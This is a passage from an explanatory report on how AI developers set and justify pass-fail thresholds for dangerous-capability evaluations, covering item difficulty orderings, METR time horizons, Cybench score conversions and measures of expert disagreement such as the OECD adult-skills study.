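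But somebody has to estimate the baseline. If a generation took 30 weeks in 2024, a fifth of that is six weeks, and a company using a four-week threshold would act too late. The word "attributable" adds a further difficulty, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI assistance. Suppose an index of AI ability used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. If extra computing power alone would have brought the rise to 16 points, AI assistance has multiplied progress by only 1.25, not 2.

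Requiring the change to be sustained prevents one lucky month from triggering the threshold, but it also delays the warning. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to be sure would have produced about three new generations. OpenAI calls this threshold a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The leading indicator would give earlier warning, but it is another threshold defined in words.

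### Whether outsiders can check the judgement

The most serious objection to overall judgement is that nobody can audit how the evidence was weighed if the method was never defined. Outsiders can see when a company breaks its own cut score, but they probably can't see when it gives one laboratory trial a little less weight because the launch is next week. The people doing the weighing may not notice either. At OpenAI, the same leadership makes the final decisions on the threshold and the release.

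Even when a company has a cut score, it might not publish it. On a test of 41 debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research, Astra scored 78%. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High self-improvement, but the text doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell how close Astra came.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though it then had to limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, so the case doesn't show it changing its verdict to suit the launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The release depended more on OpenAI's judgement that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI announced that judgement on the same day as the rating, two days before the launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,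 a commentary on the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance.

Developers can reasonably reply that judgement lets them use evidence no test designer expected. In September 2026, Anthropic said its assessment of two new models partly reflected greater uncertainty after incidents during cyber tests. A rule based on benchmark scores would have excluded those incidents. OpenAI keeps a record of its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary.

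Companies can also reply that they don't wait for certainty. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it "could not rule out" the Critical level, and Anthropic had released Opus 4 with stricter protections on the same grounds. If vague thresholds lead companies to add protections early, the vagueness does less harm. This works well for protections that cost little, but halting development costs a great deal, so a company has much more reason to decide that the evidence isn't quite strong enough.

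Companies sometimes correct themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's August Risk Report downgraded the company's February verdict. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders had to wait for the company to tell them.

### Warning levels before the threshold

Thresholds that describe a finished weapon or a complete attack also make it easier to conclude that a model falls short than that it has crossed the threshold. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole process, including parts it can't ethically test, to conclude that a model has crossed, but one missing step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. An honest company could therefore keep finding that its models fall short while the remaining steps become easier one by one. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached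 CB-2 but sensibly added protections against novel weapons anyway, although nothing it had promised in advance required them.

One proposal is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would track one bottleneck using something a company can measure, such as how long novices take to finish a laboratory task or how often a person has to correct the model. Before testing, the company would publish the levels and its planned response to each. If a model reached a level, the company would have to add protections or explain why it had not, so evidence short of a red line would still count towards caution.

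Some frameworks already have several levels, but they define them in words. As of May 2025, Microsoft's levels ran from "some assistance" for an expert making a known weapon to "meaningful uplift" for an expert developing a highly dangerous new one. In 2025, however, OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, concedes that the two levels didn't restrict releases but argues that they helped people think about how close a model was to the dangerous end of the scale.

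Measured warning levels would still need cut scores. Suppose a company had promised to act if a model made novices 1.25 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. The trial by Hong and colleagues estimated 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is above the threshold but the lower end of the interval is below it, so the company would have to say beforehand which figure counts. A mistake would matter less than it does at a red line, though, because a false alarm would lead to extra protections or another trial instead of a halt.

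OpenAI's indicative thresholds could serve this purpose with fairly small changes. The company already sets them before testing and uses them to prompt a review, which leaves room for judgement. It could also publish all of them in advance, say how many a model must cross to trigger a response, and give its reasons whenever leadership overrules the result, so that outsiders know when this happens.

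## Whether questions that are hard for people are hard for AI

A cut score treats all models with the same total as equally capable. This is reasonable if the questions can be ordered by difficulty so that a model that solves a hard one can usually solve the easier ones too. The Bookmark method needs such an order for its booklet. The Cybench workshop also needed one, because it asked experts to suppose that a particular hacking task was the hardest a model could solve. If the questions that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people, an order based on difficulty for people may put the cut score in the wrong place.

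### One score, two abilities

In a perfect order, a test-taker gets every question right up to some point and every question wrong after it. This is a *Guttman pattern*, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who worked on such scales in the 1940s. Anyone who knows the total then also knows which questions the test-taker got right. Real answers are rarely so tidy. Suppose two models take a ten-item test on which item 1 is the easiest for people and item 10 the hardest:

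| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Model B | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |

If items 9 and 10 require a working attack on a well-defended system and the developer sets the threshold at seven, both models fall below it, even though Model B can do what the test was meant to detect.

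The one-parameter model of item response theory assigns both models the same ability. It allows for some departures from the perfect pattern, but Model B departs from it on six of the ten items, which suggests that the items measure more than one thing. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which compares people and AI systems on question answering, criticises one-dimensional models for assuming a single scale of difficulty and skill.

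*Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT had an average score similar to that of high-school students on this physics test. ChatGPT usually chose a sound strategy and explained it well, then got the answer wrong because it had misread the graph. Students more often read the graph correctly but choose the wrong strategy. The two therefore needed different lessons, which a teacher could not have known from the average scores alone.

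### Ordering questions by judgement or by success

The easiest way to rank questions by difficulty is to ask experts, and sometimes it is the only way. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, gives models real phones, databases and networks to break into. Irregular plants no flaws in them, so nobody knows beforehand how hard a target is or whether there is a way in.

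Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes how Irregular scores each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it and places it in one of four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite). The score depends on factors such as the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how many people have already searched the system for flaws, how many steps an attack needs and how strong the defences are. Irregular later checks the scores against the models' results.

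Setting the difficulty scores first prevents anyone from calling a challenge easy because a model has just solved it. But a score can be wrong, and one run may succeed through luck, so Irregular judges a model on the whole set of challenges. The order also goes out of date when somebody publishes a flaw in one of the systems, because a challenge that required discovering the flaw then requires only using it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same dated snapshot.

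Some developers get AI models to do the rating instead, which is cheaper still but has given mixed results. GPT-4.1 did best of the models tested in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), but its ratings of reading and writing questions agreed only moderately with their real difficulty (0.578, where 1 is perfect agreement). All the language models had trouble recognising hard items, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were. This is a serious problem when ordering tests of dangerous capabilities, which consist mostly of hard items.

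A more direct method is to give the questions to people and count how many get each one right. For questions from the US medical licensing exam, more than 300 medical students answered each item. This method reliably ranks the questions by difficulty for medical students, but it is slow and expensive, and it doesn't work for tasks that hardly anyone can do. If none of 300 people solves either of two tasks, their results can't show which is harder.

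### Ordering tasks by human time

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, orders software tasks by how long they take people, which it measured by timing hired programmers (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The tasks take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

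That 50% is a response probability, like the one in the Bookmark method, and the choice of probability greatly affects the horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for software engineering included a range of two to eight hours, so Opus 4.5 was in the middle of that range at 50% but far below it at 80%.

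The gap between the figures also shows how loosely human time orders the tasks for this model. If the order were perfect, the model would do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so the two horizons would be the same. METR's curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × log₂(horizon / task time)))

At the 80% horizon, slope × log₂(289 / 27) must equal ln(0.8 / 0.2), which is 1.39. The logarithm is 3.42, so the slope is about 0.41, which is fairly flat. The chance of success falls from 50% on a task of 4 hours 49 minutes to 40% on one twice as long and 31% on one four times as long, which would take a person more than 19 hours. With a slope of 2, the 80% horizon would have been about three hours instead of 27 minutes.

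The curve doesn't distinguish a model that has an even chance of solving each task near its horizon from one that always solves half of those tasks and never solves the rest. Someone who can retry and recognise a good result would eventually get nearly all of the tasks done with the first model, but retrying wouldn't help with the second.

The longest tasks are also expensive to time. Lee calculates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 to time one programmer on a single 160-hour task, and it might not find anyone willing. METR therefore has few tasks at the top of its range, where the strongest models' horizons fall. It estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of around 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Whether a model passes a 10-hour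 threshold could therefore depend on which tasks METR included.

### Ordering questions by what models get right

Researchers can also estimate difficulty from AI models' answers alone. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected published results from more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions. They fitted the one-parameter model with the AI models as test-takers, then divided each set into ten groups from easiest to hardest. When they tested Qwen3 models, which were not in the original data, accuracy fell consistently from one group to the next. So a difficulty ranking based on some models' answers can hold for other models, as a cut score requires.

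The choice of models matters, though. *RankLLM* (2026) compared difficulty estimates from pools of models with people's judgements of which question in a pair was harder. The estimates matched the human consensus 90% of the time when the pool included models of many sizes, but only 39% to 64% of the time when the models were similar in size. Models of about the same strength probably succeed and fail on too many of the same questions to rank the questions well by difficulty.

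Even a good order of difficulty based on English results may not hold when a developer tests a model in another language, such as Swahili. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 48% of the items in a set of translated maths problems differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions, after allowing for models' overall ability in each language. On a broad test of knowledge, 32% did. The average shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

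Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies a similar method to whole benchmarks. Its Capabilities Index uses many models' scores on many benchmarks to jointly estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. This helps when a saturated benchmark needs replacing, because a model that saturated the old benchmark can be placed on the same scale as one tested only on a newer, harder benchmark, provided that enough models have been tested on both.

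But the index is based on the assumption that ability varies mainly along one dimension, so it is poorly suited to setting a threshold for any particular danger. A model that is excellent at mathematics and weak at biology could get the same index as one with the opposite profile, and a developer worried about pathogens would need to know which of the two it had.

Methods based on models' answers also can't show which of two questions is harder if no existing model has solved either. These questions often matter for setting the next model's pass-fail threshold, so somebody still has to rank them by judgement or by testing people.

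### How far people and models agree

The best evidence that the order of questions by difficulty differs between AI models and people comes from exams that real students have taken. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from the medical licensing exam, an English reading test and two parts of the SAT, the US college admission test. They estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers and compared it with its difficulty for students. The *rank correlation* between the two, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.13 for the medical questions and 0.39 for SAT maths, with the other two sets of questions in between.

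The 0.13 is so low partly because the questions were too easy for the models. More than 90% of the models solved 76% of the medical questions, and 70% of those in the hardest third for students. When nearly every model gets most questions right, their order of difficulty depends on a few stray mistakes, which no human ranking could match.

Li and colleagues also looked for questions that were easy for people and hard for models, and found few in these text-based exams. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3% in any of the four tests were answered incorrectly by more than half the models. Models and people differed mostly on questions that people find hard and models solved. A threshold based on human difficulty might still work in such a case, but it would have to be much higher than the one for students.

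That pattern doesn't hold for questions with pictures. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave a 22-question chemistry test to 931 high-school students and to six chatbots, 20 times each. The averages were close, at about 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots. Individual questions were another matter:

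| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | 97% | 67% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | 37% | 80% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |

Question 19 was the hardest for students, but the chatbots did better on it than on questions 6 and 7, which students found easy. Across all 22 questions, the published success rates of students and chatbots have a rank correlation of only about 0.05, so knowing which questions students found hard would barely have helped predict which ones the chatbots would fail.

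The researchers tested for *differential item functioning*, as exam boards normally do to find unfair questions. A question shows differential item functioning when people from two groups who do equally well on the rest of the exam have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a maths question with difficult wording might be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at maths. Comparing people with similar scores on the other questions excludes differences that arise only because one group is better overall.

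With the chatbots as the second group, the more reliable of two versions of this test flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 questions in a university entrance exam. To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the test 50 times. It flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but it flagged a few chemistry questions too often, including one of the 10 flagged earlier.

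Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged questions. The chatbots did relatively badly where they had to interpret diagrams of particles, pick up an implication in the wording or carry a calculation through several steps. They did relatively well where a question was designed to catch students with a common misconception. The data pooled chatbots from two generations, and the newer ones were much stronger, so some of these weaknesses may already be gone. The order of difficulty can therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

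In programming, however, there is good evidence that problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, had ten models take an eight-problem university exam at the same time as 120 students. The rank correlation between the models' and the students' pass rates on each problem was 0.87. Eight problems is a small sample, but chance alone would produce a match this close only about 1% of the time.

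Yan and colleagues also had one AI model rate the difficulty of 79 problems from 11 exams. Its ratings correlated at −0.87 with the students' pass rates, meaning that fewer students tended to pass the problems it rated harder. The correlation was weaker, at −0.55, on 106 problems from an introductory course.

One plausible explanation is that the problems in an advanced programming exam all call for much the same kind of work, but some need far more of it. A chemistry test that mixes diagrams, definitions and calculations calls for several kinds of work, so a model can be strong on one part and weak on another. The introductory course may have had a narrower range of difficulty, which makes any order of difficulty harder to detect.

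Experts' difficulty labels partly predict which questions are hard for AI. On a set of 500 competition maths problems, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that the typical difficulty for models rose with the level that people had assigned, from 1 to 5. But difficulty for models varied more within the higher levels, and in geometry and intermediate algebra some higher levels were easier for models than lower ones. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of maths problems and models' average accuracy.

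Kordi and colleagues found weaker relationships in most of their data, but they compared model difficulty with school grades, expert labels and features such as answer length, not with how many people got each question right. Their results are better evidence against using these measures as a substitute for difficulty than against using human success rates.

Setting a cut score also requires knowing where each question falls on the difficulty scale, not just ranking the questions correctly. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) makes this point in discussing the use of AI models to stand in for students. It describes an earlier experiment in which models' difficulty estimates had a typical error of 1.90, on a scale where the real difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. A person of ability 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose real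 difficulty is 0, but wrongly estimating its difficulty at 1.90 would put that chance at 13%.

### From a Cybench score to a "hardest task"

Murray and colleagues had to rely on an order when they estimated the harm from cyberattacks in December 2025. Their experts' estimates depended on the hardest Cybench task a model could solve, so the researchers needed to find that task for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from its total score, 55% on 37 tasks, and converted it in four steps:

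1. 55% of 37 is about 20 tasks solved.
2. Cybench's online collection has 42 tasks, and Anthropic had not run five of them because of technical problems. Counting those five as failures gives 20 out of 42, or 48%.
3. They ranked the tasks by First Solve Time and assumed that the model had solved the first 20. The twentieth took the fastest team 45 minutes.
4. They took the hardest task below that point for which they had estimates. This was an 11-minute task for the human experts' estimates and a 43-minute task for those from simulated experts.

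The third step assumes a perfect Guttman pattern. In results Anthropic had also published, Sonnet 4.5 scored about 99% on tasks with a First Solve Time (the fastest team's time) under 21 minutes, 50% on those from 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% on those over 90 minutes. Across these broad groups, tasks that took people longer were clearly harder for the model too. But under the rule, the model gets no credit for tasks beyond 45 minutes, although it sometimes solved tasks that had taken the fastest team more than twice that long.

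Murray and colleagues tried two other conversions, one using only the easy tasks and one adding half of the medium tasks, and considered the three results almost perfectly consistent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human experts had estimated only five tasks, and the next one above the 11-minute task ranked 24th. Any conversion that gave a rank from 11th to 23rd would have led to the same answer.

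The assumption fails badly on their other benchmark, BountyBench, which has no First Solve Times. AI models ranked its 47 tasks by difficulty using four methods, the researchers combined the rankings, and a security expert checked part of the result. The best system they knew of, based on OpenAI's o3, had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To find its "hardest task", they added these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from the easiest task onwards for as long as the sum stayed below 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated task 14 as the hardest the system could solve.

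This conversion credits the system with 12 tasks that it failed and gives it no credit for three much harder ones that it solved. The ranking may be wrong, or there may be no single ranking, and five successes are too few to tell. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that the system failed some "easier" tasks and solved some harder ones. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so the conversion probably did little harm in their study. A company that used it for a release decision could miss a model that was good at the tasks of most concern.

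### When an order can carry a cut score

An order of difficulty is most trustworthy when it comes from the answers of a varied set of models, predicts the results of models outside that set, and fits the new model's own answers. A statistical survey, *Item Response Theory* (2021), warns against interpreting the estimates before carefully checking the assumptions. For a cut score, the fit with the new model's own answers is the easiest to check. Testers can divide the questions into a few difficulty bands and see whether the model's success rate falls steadily from the easiest to the hardest, as Sonnet 4.5's did on Cybench.

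If a model's success rate falls steadily as the bands get harder, it is reasonable to set the cutoff between two bands, but not between the twentieth and twenty-first tasks, because a few misplaced tasks would move a model across it. If the success rate rises and falls from band to band, as it would for the chatbots on the chemistry test, testers shouldn't use the total score to decide whether a model passes. They could split the test by skill and set a separate cutoff for each part, though each cutoff would then rest on fewer questions.

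Human difficulty still matters because capability thresholds often describe tasks in human terms, such as taking a professional a day or defeating most graduates. Models' answers can show that one task is harder than another, but not that either meets such a description. A developer may therefore need people to define the top of the scale, and models' answers to check whether its order of difficulty holds for models. If the order differs between people and models, as it did in chemistry, a pass-fail threshold based on human difficulty can't support a claim about which tasks a model can do.

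The most harmful error in a test for a dangerous capability is to miss a model like Model B, which fails easy items and solves the hardest. A developer can guard against this with a second rule that doesn't depend on ordering the items correctly by difficulty. Before testing, the developer would mark the items closest to the feared ability, and it would investigate further if a model repeatedly solved any of them, whatever its total score. The developer would also have to report results for each item or band, at least to auditors, because a total of six doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B.

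## What disagreement among experts shows and how it is measured

Experts who agree about which questions are hard can still disagree about where to set the pass-fail threshold. Suppose one virologist sets it at 40% and another at 70%. They may be unsure, in which case each might have given a different figure on another day. They may have understood the task differently, for example because one assumed the model gets five attempts at each question and the other assumed it gets only one. Or they may hold different standards, because one thinks reliable help with a single laboratory step is already significant and the other worries only about help with the whole process.

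The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If the virologists are unsure, the organisers can recruit more judges and average their answers, since random errors tend to cancel out. If the question was unclear, the organisers should rewrite it and ask again, because an average would mix answers to two different questions. If the virologists hold different standards, somebody has to decide which standard applies, no matter how many judges there are.

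People who study AI evaluation differ on what usually causes experts to disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, criticize AI developers for routinely averaging experts' ratings as if all disagreement were noise, when much of it comes from different professional standards. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, takes very low agreement as a sign that nobody has specified clearly enough what the experts should measure. Both papers cite the same ratings by three psychiatrists, so the numbers alone evidently aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

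### How far apart the cuts are

The simplest measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the judges' cut scores. Dividing it by the square root of the number of judges gives the *standard error of the cut score*, which estimates how much the panel's average would vary if the organisers drew a new panel from the same pool of experts. If 16 judges' cut scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is 8 / √16, or 2 points.

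The standard error formula (standard deviation / √number of judges) works only if the judges are independent. Suppose 12 judges' cut scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a standard error of 2.9. If the judges sat at four tables and everyone at a table adopted the same cut score, the panel produced only four independent opinions, and the standard error should be about 10 / √4, or 5.

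Discussion among judges can greatly reduce the standard error calculated from their placements. In a study in China, *Application of the Bookmark method*, Li and Wu (2022) had 12 teachers set two cuts on a ninth-grade mathematics test, working in four groups of three over three rounds. For the higher cut, the teachers' first placements ranged from 60.0 to 76.6 points out of 100. By the third round, 11 of the 12 had chosen 67.58 and the other had chosen 66.99. The standard error fell from about 1.5 points to 0.05.

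Discussion removed the visible disagreement among the teachers but hardly moved their average, which went from 67.1 to 67.5. The final figures don't show whether the teachers persuaded each other or just settled on the middle, and they don't justify expecting a new panel's result to be within a tenth of a point of this one. Reporting only the last round therefore makes a panel look more certain than is justified.

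The standard error is also misleading when a panel splits into two camps, because it shrinks as the panel grows even if no judge supports the average. If ten judges put the cut score at 40% and ten put it at 70%, the average is 55% and the standard error is 3.4 points. With 100 judges in each camp, the average is still 55%, but the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

### Where the variation comes from

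*Generalizability theory* splits the variation in judges' answers by source. In an Angoff panel, where every judge rates every item, the sources can include differences in judges' overall strictness, differences in item difficulty, and disagreements between judges on particular items. If the organisers repeat the exercise, they can also measure the variation between rounds. The breakdown helps them decide whether to spend money on more judges, items or rounds.

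Li and Wu applied the theory to judges, groups and rounds, because each Bookmark judge gives only one placement per cut, which leaves no item ratings to analyse. For the lower of their two cuts, lasting differences between teachers in the same group accounted for 33% of the variance, and differences between groups for 7%. The overall change between rounds contributed nothing, and groups shifting differently between rounds contributed 1%. The remaining 59% came mostly from individual teachers moving their bookmarks in different directions between rounds, but it also included any variance the analysis couldn't explain.

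The squared standard error is the sum of these parts, each divided by the number of times the panel sampled it:

SE² = groups / 4 + teachers / 12 + rounds / 3 + (groups × rounds) / 12 + remainder / 36

With Li and Wu's estimates, this is 0.72/4 + 3.40/12 + 0 + 0.12/12 + 6.13/36, or about 0.64, so the standard error is 0.80 points. Doubling the number of rounds would reduce it to 0.74, doubling the size of each group to 0.65, and doubling the number of groups to 0.57. Adding groups helps most because people who talk to each other share some errors, which adding members to a group doesn't remove.

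Even the small gain from extra rounds is doubtful. The calculation treats each round as an independent sample of the teachers' opinions, but the teachers had discussed the earlier rounds.

### Agreement on individual items

Two judges can set the same cut score while disagreeing about which items are harder. If one judge gives three items chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 of being answered correctly and the other gives them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, both set a cut of 60%, but they rank the items in opposite orders. Researchers therefore also measure agreement item by item.

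The percentage of items on which judges agree is a poor measure because some agreement happens by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges say whether a borderline model could answer each of 100 questions, and they agree on 90. If each says yes to half the questions, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80. If each instead says yes to 95 questions, they still agree on 90, but there is no question that both think the model would fail. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and kappa is slightly below zero.

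Kappa suits two fixed judges who sort items into categories. It counts every disagreement equally, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* avoids both restrictions. It can handle any number of judges and missing ratings, and it can give larger disagreements more weight:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Judges who disagree more than chance would predict get a negative value.

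A third common statistic, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), estimates what share of the variance in ratings comes from real differences between the things the judges rated. It depends heavily on how large those differences are. Suppose judges mark two sets of answers, and their disagreements have a variance of 1 in both. If the answers in the first set differ greatly in quality, with a variance of 4, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the answers in the second set are all fairly similar, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. Alpha has the same weakness, so a low value of either statistic can mean that the judges disagree badly or that the answers were similar in quality.

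### Fifteen experts and a test for adults

The OECD has produced one of the most detailed records of experts disagreeing about AI. Its Survey of Adult Skills tests how well people aged 16 to 65 read and use everyday mathematics. In 2021 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists which of the survey's questions AI could answer. According to *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, they rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions from 0% (sure that AI would fail) to 100% (sure that it would succeed), and could also choose 25%, 50% ("Maybe"), 75% or "Don't know". They were told to imagine a team with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test.

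This scale combined AI's ability with the expert's confidence. A rating of 25% meant that AI probably couldn't answer the question, so an expert who was certain that AI would succeed on one attempt in four had no clear way to say so.

The experts then saw their own ratings beside the group's averages and spent four hours discussing the results, especially the questions that divided them. They could revise their ratings afterwards, but none of them did. Because they had disagreed so much about numeracy, the OECD had four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI rate the numeracy questions in September 2022.

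The table below combines figures from the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* and *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*. Ratings of 75% or 100% count as yes, and ratings of 0% or 25% count as no. The votes exclude "Maybe" and "Don't know" answers.

| | Literacy (11 experts) | Numeracy (15 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
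| Simple majority reached | 54 | 53 |
| Two-thirds majority reached | 48 | 18 |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| "Maybe" or "Don't know" answers | 20% | 12% |
| Questions AI could answer, by majority vote | 80% | 66% |

The simple majorities are almost no evidence of agreement, because a yes-or-no vote always produces a majority unless it ties, which happened on only three questions in each subject. Two-thirds majorities are better evidence, but they also arise by chance. If the experts had tossed coins, they would have reached two-thirds majorities on about 20 literacy questions and 15 numeracy questions. They actually reached them on 48 and 18, so agreement on numeracy was barely better than chance.

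The experts weren't guessing, though. An expert who guessed would have said yes to about half the questions. Instead, five of the 15 gave numeracy ratings that averaged between 0 and 20%, and four gave ratings that averaged between 80 and 100%. Experts also answered "Maybe" or "Don't know" less often in numeracy than in literacy, even though they disagreed more about numeracy, which is hard to explain if uncertainty caused the disagreement.

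The discussion revealed a better explanation for the disagreement, which was that some experts had pictured a narrow system trained for each type of question, while others had pictured one general system that could handle the whole test and similar questions outside it. For example, one numeracy question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks how much she can claim for her last trip. Experts who rated it high argued that developers could train a system on many similar tables. Those who rated it low accepted that this might work for one question, but doubted that a single system could answer all the questions.

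Both camps seemed to agree that a set of narrow systems could pass the test and that a system with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. The instructions had asked for one system per subject, but evidently they didn't make this clear enough. The two groups in the Cybench workshop, by contrast, disagreed about how criminals would use a model even after accepting the same assumption about what it could solve.

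### What clearer instructions changed

The four specialists who rated numeracy in 2022 got more information about the test, nine sample questions, and a request to describe a single system that could answer every question. They found the task clear, but one still gave very low ratings, another gave mostly high ones, and the other two were in between. As a group, their results were similar to those of the original 11.

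The experts also disagreed about whether their ratings should account for expected progress in AI. Three of them expected a development team to succeed within the year the instructions allowed, because AI was improving so quickly at mathematics. The expert with the lowest ratings judged the techniques as they stood, though he agreed that AI would probably be able to pass the test within a year. The OECD concluded that future instructions should use a shorter period.

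This suggests that an unclear question can have several ambiguities, and that fixing one may only expose another. It doesn't show that clearer instructions are useless, because the OECD changed the experts, the date and the instructions all at once, and four people are too few to separate the effects. The OECD could have tested this better by randomly splitting one group of experts in two, then giving the old instructions to one half and the new instructions to the other.

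### How the agreement rule changed a result

A score can change depending on how much expert agreement a question needs to be counted. The literacy test has 12 questions in its hardest group. Experts reached a simple majority on ten of them and voted that AI could answer seven, which the OECD reports as 70%. When the OECD required a two-thirds majority, only seven questions remained, and experts voted that AI could answer six of them, or 86%.

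The stricter rule removed three questions with close votes, and the majority had said no to two of them. No expert changed a rating. With a threshold of 80%, AI would have failed under the weaker rule and passed under the stricter one. The OECD warns against reading much into the difference because there are so few questions.

Requiring a two-thirds majority instead of a simple majority made AI look more capable because the questions without agreement were left out of the calculation. When all 12 questions are counted, the stricter rule lowers the score from 58% (seven questions with a simple majority in AI's favor) to 50% (six with a two-thirds majority). On a test for a dangerous capability, the disputed questions may be the ones that most need attention. A developer should at least report how many questions it left out and what the score would be if AI could answer all of them or none.

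### The forecast for 2026

The OECD also asked the experts what AI would be able to do in 2026. By majority vote, they expected it to answer every literacy and numeracy question. Models have moved in that direction. In 2021, some experts thought that building one system to handle text, charts and arithmetic together would require breakthroughs costing far more than $1 million. General-purpose models now outscore virologists on questions that include laboratory images, so they can probably read a newspaper bar chart.

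The claim that AI can answer *every* question is stricter, and checking it would require running a current model on all 113. The experts gave their lowest rating to a question about counting bottles in a picture, where the arithmetic is easy but the packaging hides many of the bottles. If AI failed even one question like this, the forecast would be strictly false, even if it was right about nearly everything else.

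The forecast doesn't show which camp was right about 2021, because a model passing the test now doesn't establish whether a team could have built a narrow system for it five years ago. The 2021 study also gave AI lower numeracy results than an OECD panel had in 2016, which would mean that AI got worse at mathematics in those five years. The OECD calls this implausible and suggests that the experts disagreed too much, interpreted the exercise differently or overestimated AI in 2016. The results were inconsistent even though six people served on both panels.

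### Psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses that AI models gave to invented mental-health messages. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor.

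The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed slightly more about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations than about those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or self-harm, though the paper says they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On average, ratings differed from the group's mean by 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for ADHD. Disagreement was greater on some of the most dangerous subjects, but the gap between suicide and ADHD was only about a seventh of a point.

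The experts disagreed most clearly about whether a response made the AI's limits plain. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. She explained that she gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. She gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that he gave a 4.

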